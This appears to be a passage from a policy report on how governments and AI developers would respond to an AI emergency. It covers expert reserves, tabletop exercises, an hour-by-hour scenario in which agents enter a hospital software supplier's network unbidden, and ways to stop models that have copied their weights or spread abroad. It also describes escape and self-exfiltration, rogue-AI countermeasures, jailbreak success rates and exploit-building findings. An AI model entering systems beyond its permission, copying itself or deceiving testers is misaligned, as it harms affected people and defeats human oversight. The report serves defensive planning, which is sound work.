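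Hiring them would take three to six months, even through the fastest existing routes. These routes skip the usual public competition, but each has a drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend an expert and share the cost, but a for-profit company cannot, which rules out the frontier developers. Agencies can appoint private-sector experts as consultants, but not to do work regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but offer no way to share the cost with an outside employer. That is a problem because leading researchers earn millions of dollars a year and federal pay stops at six figures.

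Security clearances add more delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take six months to over a year. If hiring and clearance happen one after the other, an expert who starts the process on the day of the attack might begin work nine months later. Most AI experts in the US with doctorates were born abroad, and those who are not citizens generally cannot get a clearance. Rules on past drug use exclude or discourage others.

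The most ambitious of the report's six recommendations is a national reserve of outside experts whom the government has already vetted. They would train together, serve for short periods and have job protection like that of military reservists. The government would appoint them as "special government employees", a status with looser conflict-of-interest rules for people who work only part of the year. The report suggests housing the reserve in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. It also proposes faster security clearances, a new hiring power, better recruiters, contracts that keep experts on call, and a census of the experts agencies already have.

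A reserve seems the best way to avoid the delay, because it gets the paperwork done before a crisis. But it would not remove the conflicts of interest. An OpenAI engineer with shares in the company should not help decide whether to shut down an Anthropic model. In an emergency, the developer would also want to keep its best people. The government could reduce both problems by drawing the experts who help make these decisions from non-profits and federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, which already have many staff with security clearances, and using company engineers mainly to explain how their own systems work.

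The government does not appear to have created such a reserve. Its main recruitment effort has been the US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, which brings early-career technologists into agencies for two years. By May 2026 the programme had hired about 200 people but only ten had started, which shows how long the steps after a job offer can take. By November 17, about 500 were at work, half the target for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The June order told the personnel office to hire more cyber specialists through the Tech Force, and the Pentagon recruits through its own branch, "War Force" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

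Five hundred extra engineers will make agencies more competent with technology, and some may be valuable in a crisis. But a junior engineer on a two-year contract is a poor substitute for someone who has spent years looking for hidden behaviour in frontier models and can help for a week.

### What the government planned in 2025 and what it has done

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for three main steps on incident response. NIST would work with industry to bring AI into the standards and methods of incident response teams. CISA would revise its response playbooks to cover AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where infrastructure operators could warn each other about threats.

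CNAS considered this a good foundation but thought it left gaps. It recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with enough money to do the job, and creating a working group under the National Security Council and the president's science office. The group would prepare contingency plans for particular scenarios and report regularly to Congress. CNAS also called for regular exercises and a review after every serious incident, and wanted AI companies to help revise the playbooks and join the sharing centre.

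The administration has carried out parts of this plan. The October guidance on control incidents fits the plan's first step, although it is for companies, not for the officials who would respond. The clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July 2026, does some of the work intended for the sharing centre and includes AI developers, as CNAS wanted. However, its members share the software flaws that AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That is different from sharing warnings that a model is itself out of control. It is unclear whether CISA has finished revising its playbooks.

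The administration has chosen different leadership. The NSA, not CAISI, decides which models have dangerous hacking capabilities, and an intelligence official heads the coordinating group. A group under the White House chief of staff may have more influence than the one CNAS proposed, but its members would still need written plans in an emergency, and the administration has not published any.

### What exercises have found

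A useful exercise tests whether the people who would respond can make the decisions assigned to them with incomplete information. The organisers might ring the real duty officer at night, have government testers log in to a developer's system, and give lawyers a deadline to draft an order. A discussion around a table can reveal that two agencies both think they are in charge, but someone has to ring the emergency phone number to find out that it is out of date.

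The best-documented recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

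The officials in the exercise spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not judge the model without relying on its developer, and they found it awkward to act against a company the state had publicly supported. Nobody had assessed how exposed the country's essential services were, so they could not tell which to protect first. They concluded that giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a general public warning or saying nothing.

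These findings come from about 50 people discussing one invented crisis, so they are weak evidence of how a government would perform. They are more convincing as a list of what officials did not know and could have found out earlier. The exercises also tested a government's willingness to act, which American planners may overlook. The US government buys AI from the leading developers and depends on them for economic growth, so it could be as reluctant as the imaginary ministers were.

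In the US, RAND has been running exercises that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise the institute ran, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer and later added signs of foreign interference. The players had to act before they knew whether they were dealing with an accident or an attack, which is realistic. CISA's first AI exercise, in 2024, was narrower. It brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to respond to a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek.

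AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have been privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said it works through a range of scenarios and does not regard them as inevitable. According to Curi, the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This may improve the laws that follow a disaster, but it does little to help engineers and officials stop one.

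### An invented emergency, hour by hour

In this scenario, a developer's monitoring system raises an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Agents built on an unreleased model have spent two days inside the network of a company that supplies software to 40 hospitals. Nobody told the agents to enter the network, and nobody has been hurt. Where current US arrangements do not settle who would decide, the table lists the most plausible official.

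| Hour | Decision | Who decides | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut off the agents? | The developer's security chief | Which agents are running and what they can reach |
| 2 | Tell the government and the software supplier? | The developer's chief executive | Whether the agents left the company's systems, and whom to call |
| 4 | Is this a national emergency, and who leads? | The president's national security adviser | The developer's account, and confirmation from the supplier |
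| 6 | Warn the hospitals? | CISA, with the health department | Which hospitals are exposed and what they should disconnect |
| 12 | Ask the developer to stop all use of the model? | The official leading the response | Whether other agents are misbehaving or have copied the weights |
| 30 | Accept the developer's explanation? | The NSA and CAISSI | Activity logs, and access to the model without its safeguards |
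| 36 | Issue a binding order? | The Commerce Secretary, with the president's approval | The test results, the legal basis and the cost to users |
| 40 | Tell the public? | The White House | What people should do, and what officials still don't know |
| 72 | Extend, narrow or end the restriction? | The official who imposed it | Proof that the agents are gone and that new controls would catch them |

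The developer has to cut off the agents without destroying the evidence. If engineers delete the machines the agents run on, nobody may learn how the agents got out. Blocking the agents' network access and preserving their logs would be better, but only a company that had built and practised this beforehand could do it in minutes.

The response could most easily fail at the hour 2 call. It is 8 p.m. on a Friday, a lawyer is advising the chief executive to be cautious, and no federal law requires the call. If the company waits until Monday morning, the hospitals lose 62 hours. Having called the same number in a drill a month earlier might make more difference than anything else in the table.

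The hospitals should hear before the public because they can disconnect the software, while most patients can only worry. But the government could not safely keep the news secret for long, because 40 hospitals and a supplier would already know.

By hour 12 the developer's best engineers have not slept, and they have to both contain the agents and explain the model to the government. A reservist with a security clearance could be reading the logs by hour 24. Without a reserve, the government would depend on whichever of CAISSI's few specialists were available.

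The order at hour 36 is the legally weakest step, because export controls would not stop the developer's American engineers from using the model. Officials would also have to decide before all the tests were finished. If the agents turned out to have copied the weights to computers elsewhere, restricting the developer would no longer be enough, and officials would have to start again with a much harder problem.

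### Whether a new body would duplicate existing ones

Governments already have agencies for cyberattacks and disasters. A standing AI emergency agency, which some governments might create, would compete with them for the same few experts and give companies one more agency to choose from when deciding whom to call. CSET would rather have the Department of Homeland Security lead the preparations, because it already knows how to manage emergencies and coordinates the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector. An AI emergency could spread across several of those sectors at once. In August a separate report called for the US to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

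The reply is that existing agencies are good at dealing with consequences, such as restoring power to a hospital, but are less able to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers or to negotiate with a developer before anybody has been harmed. CSET accepts that Homeland Security and its partners need more AI expertise. The October guidance also makes clear that a control incident may not be a cyberattack, so a cyber agency could reasonably think that someone else was responsible for handling it.

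The objection is strong against a large agency with its own response teams, but much weaker against a permanent office of perhaps 20 people. Its staff would answer the phone at all hours, keep the list of reservists, organise exercises and know which official could sign which order. CISA and the sector agencies would still protect hospitals and power companies. The office could be placed in Homeland Security, in the Commerce Department or under the Super Intelligence Force. Its location matters less than a written instruction from the president that the first call about an emergency goes to this office, and that anyone else who receives such a call passes it on.

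## Stopping a model that has been copied or runs abroad

In the hypothetical Friday-night emergency, the developer could cut off its agents because they were running on machines it controlled. If the agents had copied their weights to rented servers in another country, the developer could have done little except call the people who ran those servers. Officials therefore need to find out early where a model is running.

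### Five places a model can run

The times in the table are rough judgements. They apply only if somebody has noticed the problem and the people who have to act have practised.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | Side effects | What nobody can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers, for customers | The developer | Minutes | Customers' products and services stop working | Harm done before the cut-off |
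| A cloud company's servers | The cloud company, or the developer if it controls the account | Hours, once they know which account | Other software in the same account stops | The spread of copies already sent elsewhere |
| Inside the developer's research | The developer's security staff | Minutes | Experiments, coding and monitoring that rely on the model stop | The loss of any secrets the model has sent out |
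| Stolen copies | The government of the country where each copy runs | Days at best, perhaps never | Anything else on the same servers stops | The theft |
| Open weights on private machines | Each owner separately | Never, for all copies | Lawful users lose access if websites and cloud companies remove the model | The release |

Who controls the servers matters more than where they are. An American developer can switch off its model in an Irish data centre from California. Anthropic cut off users around the world from Fable 5 this way in June, after receiving a single letter. The Irish government could close the data centre, but the developer could serve the same customers from another country.

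A cloud company can suspend an account quickly, but it usually can't see what its customers' programs are doing, so somebody has to tell it which account to suspend. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. Officials would need to know who would detect the copying, which agency would take charge, and what legal power they had over the cloud company.

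Speed matters most when a model has escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable model escapes when it has not yet spread backup copies and still depends on servers that people can identify. A frontier model also needs many expensive chips, so a government that knew who operated the largest clusters would have fewer companies to contact. This advantage fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

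A developer can easily turn off a model it uses internally, but it may be reluctant to do so. Its engineers may rely on the model to write code and monitor other models, so turning it off could also disable some of the company's security. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping a different model ready for monitoring. Turning the model off also does not undo its past work, so if it has written training code for its successor, engineers will have to check that code before they trust the new model.

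Stolen weights are much harder to deal with, especially if a foreign state took them and is running them in its own data centres. The developer's government can impose sanctions, restrict chip sales or try to disrupt the servers, but it could not be sure that it had removed every copy. Unless the original model is dangerous to run, ordering the developer to shut it down would probably be a mistake, because defenders can use it to learn what the stolen copy can do and to find the same software flaws before the thief does.

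The last real chance to contain an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights. Afterwards, a website can delete the download page and cloud companies can refuse to host the model, which slows new users but does not remove the copies people already have.

### Steps short of withdrawal

A developer can still act after releasing a model if it keeps the weights private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses all of these options.

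The right step depends on the danger. If strangers might misuse the model, the developer can limit access to customers whose identity it has checked. This would not help if the model itself were misbehaving, since it could do so while working for a trusted customer. In that case, the developer could turn off functions such as browsing the internet or running code, so that the model could only answer questions.

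A developer can take the milder step of limiting how quickly a customer can make requests or how many agents the customer can run at once. This makes cyberattacks harder, because they often take many attempts, and gives monitors more time to notice them. It helps much less against biological misuse, where a few good answers might be enough.

Restoring an earlier model lets customers keep working, but an older model is not always safer. If OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, attackers would get a model that was less capable but much easier to jailbreak. The developer would need to add the newer safeguards to the older model before an emergency.

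Withdrawal is the last step, and the harm it causes depends largely on preparation. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to sort 6,000 referral letters a day, and its staff can sort 1,500 by hand (these numbers are invented). If the developer withdraws the model without a replacement, the backlog grows by 4,500 letters a day, and some of those letters will concern people with cancer. An older model that made more mistakes would still be far better than nothing, provided the hospital group had already tested its software with the older model.

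The developer would have to keep that older model ready to run, with enough computing power for its essential customers. It could load the older model onto the servers that had run the new one, but this might take hours, so it should decide in advance which customers to serve first. Contracts could require hospitals and power companies to test the switch once or twice a year and to keep a manual procedure for urgent work. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, operators be able to hand control to a human, reduce the system's functions, return to an earlier version, or shut the system down.

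An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would be another backup. AISI points out that nobody can change or discontinue such a model once a customer has it. This is a serious problem when the model is dangerous, but an advantage for a British hospital that fears suddenly losing its American supplier.

### How long a restriction keeps an ability scarce

Restricting a closed model is most useful while no similar model is freely available. The UK's AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Its paper *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November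 4, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9.

Fable 5, the other model under the June export controls, now has a rough open-weight equal too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on an index of general ability when Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. The index does not measure hacking specifically, so Ergo may be weaker than Fable 5 at hacking. But within six months of the order, foreign nationals could download models close to both of those it had barred them from using.

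Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind the best closed models in general ability when its weights came out. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. This difference may arise because some developers tune their models to do well on public tests. A planner who assumed a five-month gap in hacking would be near the middle of these estimates, but should be ready for a shorter one.

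How long the government has to prepare also depends on when it learns of the danger. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on January 1 and releases it on March 1, and an equally capable open model appears on August 1. The government has seven months if it learns of the danger in January, but three if it first learns in May from somebody who has found a way around the safeguards.

Restricting the closed model would probably not change the August date much, unless the open model's developer was training on the closed model's answers. A restriction that lasted all year would therefore, for its last five months, keep a tool from honest customers while criminals could download an equally capable open model. This is a better argument for a time limit than the cost to the developer. It also suggests that officials should review a restriction whenever a strong open model comes out.

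A rival's closed model can arrive even sooner. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. About a month after Anthropic announced it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). After that, restricting Anthropic alone would have achieved very little. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and private weights, so it was less useful to attackers than an open model of the same ability.

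The US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). A ban could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but it would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka found to be about three months ahead of Ergo. An American ban would do more good if American companies led in open models, or if China adopted a similar rule.

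### How defenders could use the time

The best example so far is Project Glasswing, in which selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, found that it could also build complete attacks without help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but US government testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

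Finding a software flaw protects users only once they have the repair. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3 on repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model worked backwards from the repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks only required a victim to load a web page. A software maker that publishes repairs weeks before delivering them could therefore make its users less safe.

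With five months, a government could start by having the restricted model search for security flaws in the software that most hospitals, banks and power companies share. The software makers would prepare fixes privately and publish details of the flaws only when users could install the fixes. Operators could then spend most of the remaining time installing them, starting with systems reachable from the internet. Some old medical and industrial equipment will never get a fix, so its owners would have to disconnect it or protect it better. Before the restriction ended, testers could run the model again to check whether the fixes worked.

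This plan works only if defenders can use the model during the restriction. An order that withdrew it from everyone, as happened with Fable 5 in June, would waste that time because defenders would lose access too. The defenders would also need to include more than a few large companies, since a small water company is as exposed as a bank and has fewer engineers.

Open models will also be cheap for attackers. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Defenders benefit from low prices too, but they have to close every way in because an attacker needs only one.

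The same five months might help less against a biological danger. Companies that make synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on orders within a few months, but developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking, so the gap in biology may be different.

### Large-scale options against a rogue AI

The hardest case is a hostile AI that has spread to computers in many countries and threatens people on a very large scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assessed three extreme options that the United States might in principle carry out quickly and alone, and concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

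The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The strongest effects would cover a fairly small area, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, perhaps including those in large data centres. The pulse could do more damage to the power grid, which people would need to fight the AI and survive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

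Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would still disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces. It would also be very hard, because engineers built the internet to survive failures. Vermeer considered three methods: interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting cables and exchange points. The directory may be the easiest target for the US, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there and the others are in friendly countries. But disabling it would hinder people far more than a capable AI, which could use the numerical addresses instead. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

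The third option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or search for and delete copies of it. These would be more precise than the other two options, but nobody has shown that they would work against a sophisticated opponent. They could also get out of control.

Vermeer did not assess local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them. Gruetzemacher is also somewhat more hopeful about shutting down networks, arguing that a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI even if it did not completely stop its spread. Gruetzemacher would use hunting programs mainly to clean up afterwards. The cleanup could take a long time because an AI might hide its weights in pieces on ordinary people's devices, so Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers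 check them. Replacing the affected equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but governments would be unlikely to pay for that unless the damage had been enormous.

These options are so bad because the AI has already spread. Vermeer's main advice is to prevent the spread and to plan with other countries beforehand. The plan would need to cover basics such as how one government tells another that it is about to cut a shared cable and isn't attacking.

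### What governments can tell each other

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel that could carry such a message. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using its term for AI, and China's State Council said it was for "AI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

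| Channel | What it carries | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | AI incidents, apparently without a public definition | None made public |
| US–China dialogue | Views on risks and benefits | First meeting due by November 2026 |
| British and American testing institutes | Joint tests of models | A test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Developers' reports of serious incidents | Unclear |
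| G7 Hiroshima process | Developers' voluntary answers about how they manage risks, which the OECD publishes | Routine publication, not emergencies |

The US–China channel would be most useful if a model from one country attacked something in the other without being ordered to. If the July break-in had hit a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, American officials could have explained that a test had gone wrong, described how to recognise the agents, and asked the hospital to save its records. Chinese officials might have suspected a cover story for a deliberate attack, but they would have had more reason to believe the explanation if the two countries had already exchanged reports of smaller accidents.

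Neither government seems to have said publicly who would answer a call or how quickly. Unless they have settled this in private, they could start by agreeing on a short list of events to report, such as a model escaping across a border or criminals stealing a model's weights. Each side will be reluctant to reveal weaknesses in its companies' security, so the first message need only identify the danger and what the other side should disconnect. Regular test calls would show whether the channel works at night and during a political dispute.

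The testing institutes have used a more modest link. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, between its release on July 16 and the planned publication of its weights by July 27 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. If the result had been alarming, they would have had at most 11 days to warn defenders, and no power to make Moonshot wait. Even so, testing a model before its weights are public is much better than starting afterwards.

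The European and G7 arrangements are less suited to an emergency. The AI Office can learn about an incident from a developer, but its reporting rules were not designed for urgent communication between governments, and the G7 questionnaire mostly covers companies' normal practices. If a stolen model were running on rented servers in Brazil or Malaysia, officials would probably have to rely on the ordinary contacts between national cyber agencies and police forces. A government can prepare by collecting those contact details now, starting with the countries that have the largest data centres, and asking each country what evidence it would need before disconnecting a server.
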